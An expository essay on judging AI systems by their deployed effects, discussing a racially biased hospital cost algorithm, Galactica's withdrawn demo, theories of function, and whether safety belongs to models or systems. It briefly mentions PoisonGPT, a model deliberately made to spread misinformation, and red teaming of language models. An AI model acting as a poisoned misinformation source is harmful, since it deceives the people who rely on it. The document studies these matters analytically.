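# Judging AI systems by deployed effects rather than designer intentions

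## What it means to judge an AI system by its effects

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm that nobody who worked on it wanted. Software that ranks patients or screens job applicants often passes through several organisations before it affects anyone, and its designers control only part of that process. One principle for assessing such systems is therefore that their safety depends on how people build them into their work and use them, not on what their designers meant them to do.

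Designers here are the people who decide how a system works. Judging a system by its deployed effects means judging it by the differences it makes to people and institutions once it is in use, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a triage tool that misses one urgent case in ten would still be an improvement in a hospital whose staff had been missing two in ten.

People use the principle to answer four questions:

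- What is the system for?
- Is it safe?
- Are its designers to blame for the harm it does?
- Who should bear the cost of that harm?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for drafting letters, and some customers use it to work out drug doses. One can reasonably hold that the chatbot is for drafting letters and also that it is unsafe in those customers' hands. Its designers may still be blameless if they had no way to foresee the use. A court might make the company pay anyway, because the company can spread the loss over all its customers and an injured patient cannot. People can also be to blame without causing harm. Someone who writes software to defraud pensioners has done wrong even if the program never runs.

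### From intention to effect

Four steps lie between what designers want and what happens to people, and each can go wrong:

intention → specification → built system → use → effect

The specification states in measurable terms what the software has to compute. Designers' intentions are usually less precise, such as finding the patients who need help or hiring good people. Need and merit have no single measure, so designers tend to substitute something already recorded in a database. If the substitute differs from what they wanted, the specification departs from their intentions before anyone has written any code.

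Ordinary engineering errors, such as bugs, too little data, or a model that predicts badly for some groups, can make a built system depart from its specification. Testing the software against its specification can find these errors, but not faults in the specification itself.

The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market for an intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law). Labels, instructions, advertising and other evidence establish what that use is. The deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the system in its own work. It decides which staff see the output, what score triggers action and whether anyone may overrule the system. It can also choose a use that the provider never offered, or start using a system before it is ready. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) classifies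 harm from such premature use separately, as "inappropriate deployments", because nobody involved has abused the system.

Even when an AI system is used as intended, its effects depend on where it is used. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers funded largely by the US National Science Foundation, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

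A break at any of these points can create a hazard, a condition in which a system can cause harm, whether or not any part of it has failed. François and colleagues distinguish hazards from harms, which are the bad outcomes themselves, and from risks, which include how likely and how severe those outcomes are. A hazard may therefore exist for years before it hurts anyone, or before anyone notices the harm.

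### The hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traces an American case from the software's inputs to patients' later medical records. Outsiders usually have to test a commercial algorithm by its outputs alone, but these researchers also had the inputs, the quantity the software was built to predict and the medical records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were then scoring roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

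The system was intended to find patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Working out who will benefit is a difficult causal problem, and according to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems avoided it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developers in turn measured need by a patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

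The software worked technically. It used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the next year's spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The developers had also left race out of the inputs. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call this precaution "fairness through unawareness" and point out that it is weak because most of the remaining data already reflect past discrimination.

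The hospital then used the scores to automatically identify everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme, and it asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients still face obstacles such as transport and the demands of work or child care. The researchers also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of lower trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

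To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A head count would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up only 11.9% of the sample and so looked over-represented even before the correction.

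The 46.5% comes from a simulation that sorted patients by illnesses that appeared in their records during the year in question, whereas a working tool has to predict those illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, and these are a better guide to what a replacement could do. The algorithms differed only in their label, the quantity to be predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

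| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group but made the forecast of cost moderately worse. These figures measure who gets selected, not how much healthier anyone would have become, and they compare the tool with a better tool. The study did not test whether Black patients did worse under the original tool than they would have with no algorithm, a comparison that a full account of deployed effects would require.

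On this evidence, the specification did not match the intention. The mistake was not unusual. Part of the programme's goal was to reduce costs, and the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind.

The paper did not name the product, but press reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The company responded, in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, that the researchers had shown the cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It also said, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, that the model was just one of many data elements for choosing patients. This second defence places the fault in how the model was used rather than in what it was designed to predict. It has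 limited support at the hospital in the study. Doctors there had other information about their patients, but 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random within each band of scores.

In October 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter, which Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes, called the results unacceptable and unlawful "whether intentional or not". The standard is similar under disparate impact law, where a rule or tool is judged by whether it disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever its author intended.

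By then the manufacturer had repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patient records and confirmed the finding. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to add such improvements to a later version of the product but does not report a release.

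From November 2019, an initiative at the University of Chicago helped health systems list the algorithms they were using and check them for bias, according to Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*. After working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues concluded in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that biased algorithms were in use throughout the healthcare system. In July 2024, New York issued guidance that makes insurers test AI tools for disproportionate effects and look for less biased alternatives. It also holds insurers responsible for biased decisions produced by an outside supplier's tool, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, but not the selection of patients for care. Researchers have also looked for ways to catch a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing,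 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the choice between cost and health and found that a new method could identify the less biased label from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

The four questions have different answers here. UnitedHealth saw the model as a tool for predicting cost, while the hospital used it to find people who needed care. The evidence counts against the model's safety. On blame, the researchers described the bias as inadvertent and the choices behind it as reasonable, but Obermeyer later held people responsible. "We should be getting angry at ourselves", he said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, because algorithms do what we tell them to do. None of this settles who, if anyone, owes something to the patients the programme passed over.

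### Two definitions of AI safety

Whether the hospital algorithm counts as a safety failure depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field by harm. A research project belongs to it if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Other definitions bring in intention. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues was about "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a search for the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rightly quote both as close to their own definition, but the word "unintended" matters when a system harms people by doing what its designers asked.

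These are definitions of a research field, but each suggests a test for a single system. One is whether the system does what its designers intend, and the other is whether it avoids harming people. The cost model passes the first test, going by the company's account of what it was designed to do. But it fails the second, at least if one counts it as a harm when sicker patients lose places to healthier ones because of a poorly chosen label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on this kind of bias belongs fully within AI safety, though researchers in the field have often treated it as marginal.

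The verdict of the intention test depends on which intention counts as the real one, and in this case there were at least three candidates: predicting costs, finding patients with complex needs, and saving money. A defender of the test could fairly reply that the designers' real aim was to find people in need, and that by this standard the algorithm fails both tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had something similar in mind when it warned about systems whose assigned objectives do not fully capture what people really want. But this reply doesn't help with systems whose designers want the harm. François and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a model that someone deliberately made to spread misinformation, which passes the intention test on any reading if it works.

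The harm test requires some agreement about which outcomes are harms and how to measure them, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that safety research mostly takes both for granted. *Science of Safe AI* reports that its participants could not find one concise definition of safety, though they agreed that it depends on context and that designers should expect people to use systems in unintended ways. Accidents in which every component worked as specified give safety engineers another reason not to equate safety with meeting designers' intent. The harm test also does not settle questions of accountability, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as primarily a matter of justice for the people an AI system has already harmed, and so as largely separate from making systems safe.

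## Whether a system's purpose is what it does

UnitedHealth and the hospital disagreed about what the cost model was for. One way to settle such a disagreement is to set aside what everyone says and look at the results. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, turned this approach into the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. He used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*.

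Beer's examples came from everyday annoyances. The maker of Beer's car supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that other things broke before the local garage could finish a repair. Beer guessed that the company saw this as a way to tie up as little money as possible in parts. To the customer, it was a system for not supplying parts. Beer lived in west Wales, forty miles from a main-line station, and had to reach it on a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. Beer concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage Stafford Beer from travelling by rail.

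Beer admitted that these examples might be absurd, but thought they showed that observers impute purposes to systems. Quality Digest quotes a line from the book: "A good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer's introduction to the book describes the word "system" as a conceptual tool. In a later address, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer called the slogan "bald fact" and a better place to start than good intentions. But if purposes come from observers, the car company and its customer can both be right, and the slogan's phrase "the purpose" is too strong because a system can have more than one.

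The systems theorist Donella Meadows gave a more careful version in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). She advised watching a system for a while, because "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". If a frog turns right, then left, then around, and catches a fly each time, its purpose has to do with catching flies. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but puts little money or effort into it, the government must have other purposes. Meadows infers purpose from what the frog adjusts its movements to achieve and where the government puts its resources, rather than from the final result. A system can also have a purpose that nobody in it intended. Drug dealers, police, governments and people in pain all pursue their own ends, and together they sustain an addiction problem that none of them wanted.

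### Failures and side effects

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the slogan in April 2025, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. If it were true, Alexander wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital's staff try to cure as many people as possible, but cancer is hard to cure. The bus system's emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers. Taken literally, the slogan rules out the failures and side effects that ordinary talk about purpose allows for. Alexander suggested that its admirers try saying "No system has ever failed at its purpose" instead.

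Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends assuming from the start that a system's results are exactly what its design calls for, so "the machine is never broken". When innocent people stay in jail because they cannot afford bail, Dash concludes that the system is working correctly. This assumption may stop people from making excuses for bad institutions, but it would treat the hospital algorithm's racial bias as a design goal, when the evidence points to a badly chosen label.

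A note by nelhage (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to two uses of the slogan. Engineers use it as advice to study what a system actually does. In political arguments, people use it to infer a motive, reasoning that if a harm persists, perhaps someone wants it. nelhage considers the second use a fair heuristic that other evidence can outweigh. Alexander thinks that in practice it mostly pushes people from a balanced view of why institutions fail towards a paranoid one.

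### What the slogan's defenders meant

Alexander's readers defended the slogan in many ways, and the follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, lists nine meanings. One commenter, Tom J, took it to mean that outsiders should treat a system as a black box and record what it does, because they cannot tell which of its behaviours anyone intended. Engineers use the slogan this way, and nelhage calls this use almost a truism, though a useful one for checking whether a piece of software really logs a message or is only supposed to.

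Alexander accepts black-box analysis as a method for specialists, like behaviourism in psychology, but not as a guide to everyday judgment. When President Biden banned sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, a strict black-box analyst would have had to consider whether he wanted to save Chinese buyers from inferior products. Other people could dismiss that idea because they knew Biden's stated goals and the politics.

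The black-box reading is still useful for discovering effects, but it does not identify a purpose. A full record of the buses would include passengers, carbon dioxide and (Alexander's example) crushed ants, without showing which of them the buses are for. Meadows's frog example suggests that watching how a system responds to change can partly solve this problem. Alexander uses this kind of evidence for the hospital, whose managers would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients but would fire anyone who proposed bringing a rising cure rate back down to 66%. A system's behaviour can therefore be evidence for a stated purpose even when its results fall short of that purpose.

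*Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...* offers another defence, which is that some organisations get poor results because of what they reward. Reddy, who wrote it, concedes the counterexample of the cancer hospital, where the difficulty of the problem explains the poor results. But civil servants may hope to deliver rapid change while working in a service that encourages caution, and in such cases Reddy would infer the purpose from the outcome. This view distinguishes the goals of individuals from the purpose of a system. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, and an average of their goals may be something that none of them wants. Alexander answers that "goal" and "purpose" are synonyms, and that one can say the service aims at rapid change but has perverse incentives.

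robotelvis (2025), in *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards*, proposes to drop outcomes and look only at incentives. The author, who used to work at Meta, says that the company judged its employees on getting people to spend more time on their screens clicking on ads, whatever it said about human connection. At Google Search, by contrast, people really did get rewarded for making search useful. Commenters objected that an organisation can reward the wrong thing by mistake. A political party that wants change needs power, and therefore donations, so rewards for fundraising don't prove that money is its purpose.

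People can test the claim about incentives, however they define "purpose", by changing the rewards and seeing whether the outcome changes. A bad outcome alone is weak evidence for the claim. Alexander points out that fire departments would have less to do if there were no fires, yet nobody expects abolishing the departments to reduce fires. Likewise, other forces might drive home prices up even if a housing agency kept them slightly lower than they would otherwise have been, so the rise alone wouldn't show that the agency was to blame.

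A third group of commenters read the slogan as a claim about acceptance. Rob argued that anyone who keeps a system going while knowing its outcomes has tacitly accepted them as its real purpose. On this account, Beer's clients defended failing systems by restating what the systems were for, and the slogan was his reply. Alexander doubts that many people defend systems this way, since defenders of a failing programme usually ask for more money or blame someone else.

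The argument is weaker when it moves from accepting an outcome to aiming at it. New York's officials know that buses produce emissions and keep running them, but emissions are hardly the purpose of the service. Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a test drawn from the Catholic principle of double effect: would the system switch if it could get the good result without the bad one? Alexander liked the test but noted that a system may have no single answer. A charity's board might gladly cut its chief executive's high salary if the poor lost nothing by it, but the chief executive might not want to. robotelvis suggests a better description for such cases: a system's purpose is to do one thing "and tolerate" another.

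The acceptance reading therefore fails as a definition of purpose, but it contains a reasonable claim about responsibility, that people who know about a harm and can prevent it cannot excuse themselves by citing a good purpose. However, one of robotelvis's commenters warns that harms often continue through inertia, or because nobody knows who has the authority to act. The claim would apply to UnitedHealth only from the time it had the evidence of bias. How much a lack of bad intent lessens blame is a separate moral question.

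### Philosophers on function

Philosophers have debated the same problem, usually using the examples of hearts and tools, and have stated the options more exactly. The simplest theory is that an artifact's function is whatever its maker intended it to do. This theory can explain failures, because a broken or badly designed tool keeps its function. One commenter on robotelvis's post defends this view for systems in general, "even if the designer is rubbish at their job". Another asks who counts as the designer of California's high-speed rail, the administrators who run it or the legislature.

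Robert Cummins's "Functional Analysis" (1975) defines function without referring to a maker. Informally, *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an explanation of some capacity of *s*, if *x* can do *F* in *s* and this ability is part of a correct explanation of that capacity. A heart has the function of pumping relative to the body's capacity to circulate blood. A part's function therefore changes with the capacity one wants to explain. A bus engine's function is to turn the wheels if one is explaining how a city moves commuters, and to emit carbon dioxide if one is explaining how the city warms the climate. Cummins's definition makes Beer's point about observers precise, but it has the same trouble separating functions from side effects.

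Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) separates them by asking why the thing is there. According to Wright, the function of *X* is *Z* if two conditions hold:

- *X* is there because it does *Z*.
- *Z* is a consequence of *X* being there.

Emitting carbon dioxide meets the second condition for buses but not the first. A commenter on robotelvis's post makes much the same point, that emitting carbon dioxide does not produce next year's buses, while successfully transporting people does. robotelvis replies that it is easy to invent a story in which any bad effect keeps an organisation alive. The philosopher Christopher Boorse raised a different problem, using the example of a hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is surely not its function.

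Ruth Millikan's theory adds a history of copying. An item has *F* as its proper function if it is a reproduction of earlier items that did *F* and exists partly because they did. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, because earlier hearts pumped and so helped their owners have descendants. A new invention has no such ancestors, but Millikan lets it take a derived function from whatever produced it, such as its designer's intention. For the first product of its kind, her theory therefore gives nearly the same answer as the simplest one.

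Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base their theory of functions on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions with an object that should achieve some goal, and designers produce one along with the object. To ascribe a function to the object, a person must believe, with good grounds, that it has a certain capacity when people follow the plan and that this capacity helps explain the plan's success. The plan's developers must also have chosen the object for that capacity and communicated the plan to others. Users can become designers in this sense. A clinic that works out a new use for a chatbot and teaches it to other clinics has made a new use plan, even though the software is the same. The legal concept of intended use similarly depends on what a provider communicates, not on what its engineers privately hoped for.

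### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel draws on use plans to work out when an AI system respects a value such as safety or fairness. He distinguishes intended values, which its designers aim at, from realised values, which its operation brings about, and places embodied values between them. A technical artifact embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to contribute to that value, under appropriate circumstances, because someone designed it for that value. A sea dike embodies safety from flooding. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to help patients, and a bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

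Van de Poel thinks that neither intentions nor results are enough to assess the system itself. Well-meaning designers can build something useless. Results become known only after release, and some come from misuse or bad luck, so one fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe. Comparing the three kinds of value also helps show what needs fixing. If the system embodies what its designers intended but the results are bad, changing how people use it may be enough. If it does not embody what they intended, the design has to change. And if it has an effect that nobody foresaw, such as discrimination, the designers may need to add a value to their list.

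The hardest case for this theory is a recommender system that regularly traps its users in filter bubbles, though its designers never intended that. By van de Poel's definition, the system embodies no bad value, which he admits may seem mistaken. But if the definition didn't require intention, every bread knife would embody killing. Van de Poel answers that once a bad effect occurs systematically, designers must try to avoid it, and a system that goes on producing it fails to embody the opposite good value. That is reasonable as ethics, but someone who only wants to know whether the recommender is safe still has to look at its realised values.

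AI makes the gaps between the three harder to close. A system that adapts in use can lose a value its designers built into it. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that self-learning makes AI more prone to unintended consequences than older technology. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research papers, applies the three-part distinction and finds a significant gap between the values. Transparency was the most commonly cited intended value, ahead of fairness and accountability, but one of the papers reviewed found that explanations can give people an unjustified belief that an AI system is trustworthy.

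### Galactica

Meta's Galactica shows how these theories apply to a real AI system. It was a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and Meta said it could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". According to Cybernetic Forests' *The Purpose of a System is What it Does*, its training data included 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes. Meta's researchers wanted to help scientists who were "buried under a mass of papers", and they advised against using it for general knowledge such as the capitals of Malaysian states, which was "not the intended use-case".

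On 15 November 2022, Meta put a demo of its Galactica language model on a public website. Visitors could ask for a wiki entry, a literature review or a research paper on nearly any subject, as Silicon UK reported. They got text in the style of academic papers, but some references were inaccurate and others were to works that did not exist. An article on the nerve agent VX included a warning about lasting effects on aquatic wildlife but omitted that VX kills people. Another described bears in space. When users asked about AIDS, a content filter blocked the request and displayed a reminder that this was "a scientific language model", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

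Opinions of Galactica's usefulness varied. Silicon Republic reported that the researcher Michael Black warned that its realistic but wrong text would slip into scientific submissions. Enric Domingo, a machine learning engineer, at first found it a very interesting tool for exploring new topics, then noticed that it gave sources only for wiki articles and suspected that many were missing or wrong. The team paused the demo on 17 November. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) includes its statement. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model's code remained available.

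The theories of function give these answers:

| Theory | Galactica's function |
|---|---|
| Maker's intention | Helping scientists to find and use knowledge |
| Causal role (Cummins) | Drafting text for a researcher, faking papers for a hoaxer, or collecting queries for Meta, depending on what one wants to explain |
| Reason for persisting (Wright) | Unclear for the demo, which closed within days |
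| History of copying (Millikan) | Only what it derived from its designers' intentions |
| Use plan (Houkes and Vermaas) | Different for the paper and the website |

Ross Taylor, a member of the Galactica team, explained in remarks posted on Simon Willison's Weblog that the team had wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, partly to help train later models. The demo therefore had a purpose, collecting queries, that the model did not.

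Cybernetic Forests applied Beer's slogan to Galactica and concluded that it was "a misinformation engine", because the demo quickly produced convincing but inaccurate papers on any topic. That fairly describes something the demo could do, but it leaves out the people who used it to explore a subject. It is also a claim about capability, and Meta's head of AI objected that nobody had documented any actual harm. Cybernetic Forests replied that critics should point out conceivable harms before disasters happen. Both can be right, because a system can be hazardous before it hurts anyone.

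Under the use-plan theory, the fault is more specific. In the paper, Meta's researchers told readers not to rely on the model for general knowledge, but the website offered to write about nearly anything. Taylor complained that journalists had "queried it outside its domain", but also admitted that the overstretched team of eight should have known better than to release a base model without checks. The complaint is reasonable for the bears in space, but not for the nerve agent, which is a scientific subject. It also doesn't cover the invented references in a literature review, since Meta had advertised the model for that task.

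In van de Poel's terms, reliable knowledge was an intended value that Galactica did not embody, much like well-being in the badly designed pacemaker. The model itself needed work, not just better instructions. The research still had value. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* praises the model's results on mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions, and argues only that Meta should have assessed the demo more thoroughly before release.

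The acceptance reading gives a mixed result. The team's four disclaimers on the demo show that it knew the model made things up, and it released the demo anyway. But it withdrew the demo within days. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with the same weakness, described the problem openly and kept the service running. If a known and continuing result were a system's purpose, one purpose of ChatGPT would be to make things up. Asking Wright's question leads to a more sensible answer, since people presumably kept using ChatGPT for its help and put up with its mistakes.

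Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, later said that Galactica was never meant to be a product and made things up less than other models did. She blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. If she is right, the expectations each company set may have mattered more to the fate of the two systems than how often each was wrong.

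## Whether safety belongs to a model or to the way it is used

Settling what Galactica was for would not settle whether it was safe, and many engineers think that question has no answer for a model by itself. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus whatever people put around it, such as a website, filters, other software and the staff who act on the results. The post *AI as systems not just models* compares the model to a car engine.

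The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A thing is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm.
2. Whether a model's output causes harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with what safeguards.
3. Tests of a model alone leave out the users, their purposes and the safeguards.
4. Therefore, tests of a model alone cannot show that it is safe.

An email illustrates the second premise. Suppose someone asks a language model to write a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that they need to open a link. The message is ordinary office mail if a manager sends it, but phishing if a criminal sends it to trick the employee into opening a malicious page or file. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the malicious part is the page or attachment, which the model never receives.

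The conclusion follows only if the second premise holds for every output that matters. If an output did harm in every setting, a test could show that a model producing it was unsafe. If a model were too weak to do serious harm in any setting, a test might show that too.

### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

The first two premises come from safety engineering, and their best-known advocate there is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson leaves a system's stakeholders to decide which losses are unacceptable.

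A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have still worked as designed. Leveson also imagines someone firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

One of her longer examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The ship was not on its usual route, and at high spring tides the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach its upper car deck, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to schedule, the first officer left the car deck before anyone had closed the bow doors, as was common practice. The crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep in his cabin. The captain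 could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. Water flooded the car deck, which had no dividers, and ran to one side when the ship turned.

One person did fail in the *Herald* accident. But a sister ship had sailed with its bow doors open a few years earlier and arrived safely, so the open doors alone were not enough to sink the *Herald*. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions that fitted the information they had, without knowing how those decisions would combine. The hospital algorithm is a clearer example of harm without any part failing, because it predicted costs accurately.

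Leveson concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property". Making a part more reliable can increase the danger. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it can do more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher.

### Khlaaf on safety and intent

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, applied this distinction to AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper she wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits. She argues that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what it was intended to do. They often describe their aim as value alignment, which means designing AI systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values. Khlaaf says an engineer would call that a system requirement, a statement of what the system must do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety concerns the harm that could result even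 if the system meets that requirement.

Her example is an automated car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car get into the correct lane in time, which it could do by cutting off a motorcyclist. Engineers therefore ask what harm the manoeuvre could cause and derive a separate safety requirement. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone else who is travelling legally brake, speed up or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared.

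An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not endangering motorcyclists, so a fully aligned car would never cut in. Khlaaf answers that even a system with well-meant specifications can cause harm nobody has thought of, and that only a deliberate search for hazards will find it. This seems right, since nobody can write down everything people care about. It means that safety requires more than alignment, but it doesn't make alignment irrelevant to safety.

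Khlaaf also objects to the tests that AI developers have borrowed from other fields. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random, but software failures come from the design, so engineers learn little about them from a failure rate for each part. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The term "red teaming" changed meaning when it moved from cybersecurity to AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model to see if it will produce harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. Three years later, *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, made the related criticism that red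 teams for generative AI attack the model instead of the whole system, and that their work lacks a connection to real-world harm.

Khlaaf's remedy is the operational design domain, an idea from automated driving. It is a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car may be able to drive itself safely on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. For an AI system, the description would cover:

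- the field of application;
- the people involved, including those the system makes decisions about;
- the points at which harm could enter, from training data to the user interface;
- groups that may face discrimination;
- the organisation's own assets, such as its data.

Assessors look for hazards in these conditions, then rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model produces biased text that hurts some groups more than others. This hazard has a severity of "critical" and a likelihood of "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

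A general-purpose model is not offered for one particular use, so Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use. She considers this more productive than evaluating the model for every conceivable task. She acknowledges that estimating likelihoods for AI is an unsolved problem. Stating a model's intended domain in writing also does not, alone, stop people from using it for other things, as the Galactica demo showed.

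### When it helps to change the model

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developers would have to stop it from writing any emails. To be certain it could not help anyone make a biological weapon, they would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests, because most of the questions someone making a weapon would ask concern ordinary biology. Even a model that never produced a false statement could help with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

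They therefore want most defences placed where the attacks happen. Email scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, more easily than it can judge each request as it arrives. Red teams would give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, instead of asking whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

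In May 2024, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. Finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that aligning and testing models is useful and that their rule has exceptions. Their own examples show what separates the exceptions from the rest:

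| Output | Acceptable use | Harmful use | Cost of refusing every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive email | Marketing | Phishing | Very high |
| Answers about synthetic biology | Research | Work towards a weapon | High |
| Intimate images of adults | With consent | Without consent | Low enough for many developers to accept |
| Child sexual abuse material | None | Any | None |

Training a model to refuse works best for the cases in the last two rows, where the output is harmful no matter who uses it or people lose little by going without it. It also works better for closed models, which the provider keeps on its own computers, because people who download an open model can often train the refusals away.

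Another good reason to change the model is that its errors otherwise turn up in every product built on it, so a provider that corrects them helps all its deployers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think studying models makes sense when people rely on them too much for legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation in which most models had high error rates on questions about elections.

One of Leveson's cases shows that although safety is a property of the whole system, a single component may still need changing. In 1994 a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a modification for the aircraft's flight control computers, but nobody had labelled the computer problem a cause of those incidents. The modification was therefore only "recommended", and the airline put it off until the computers next needed repair.

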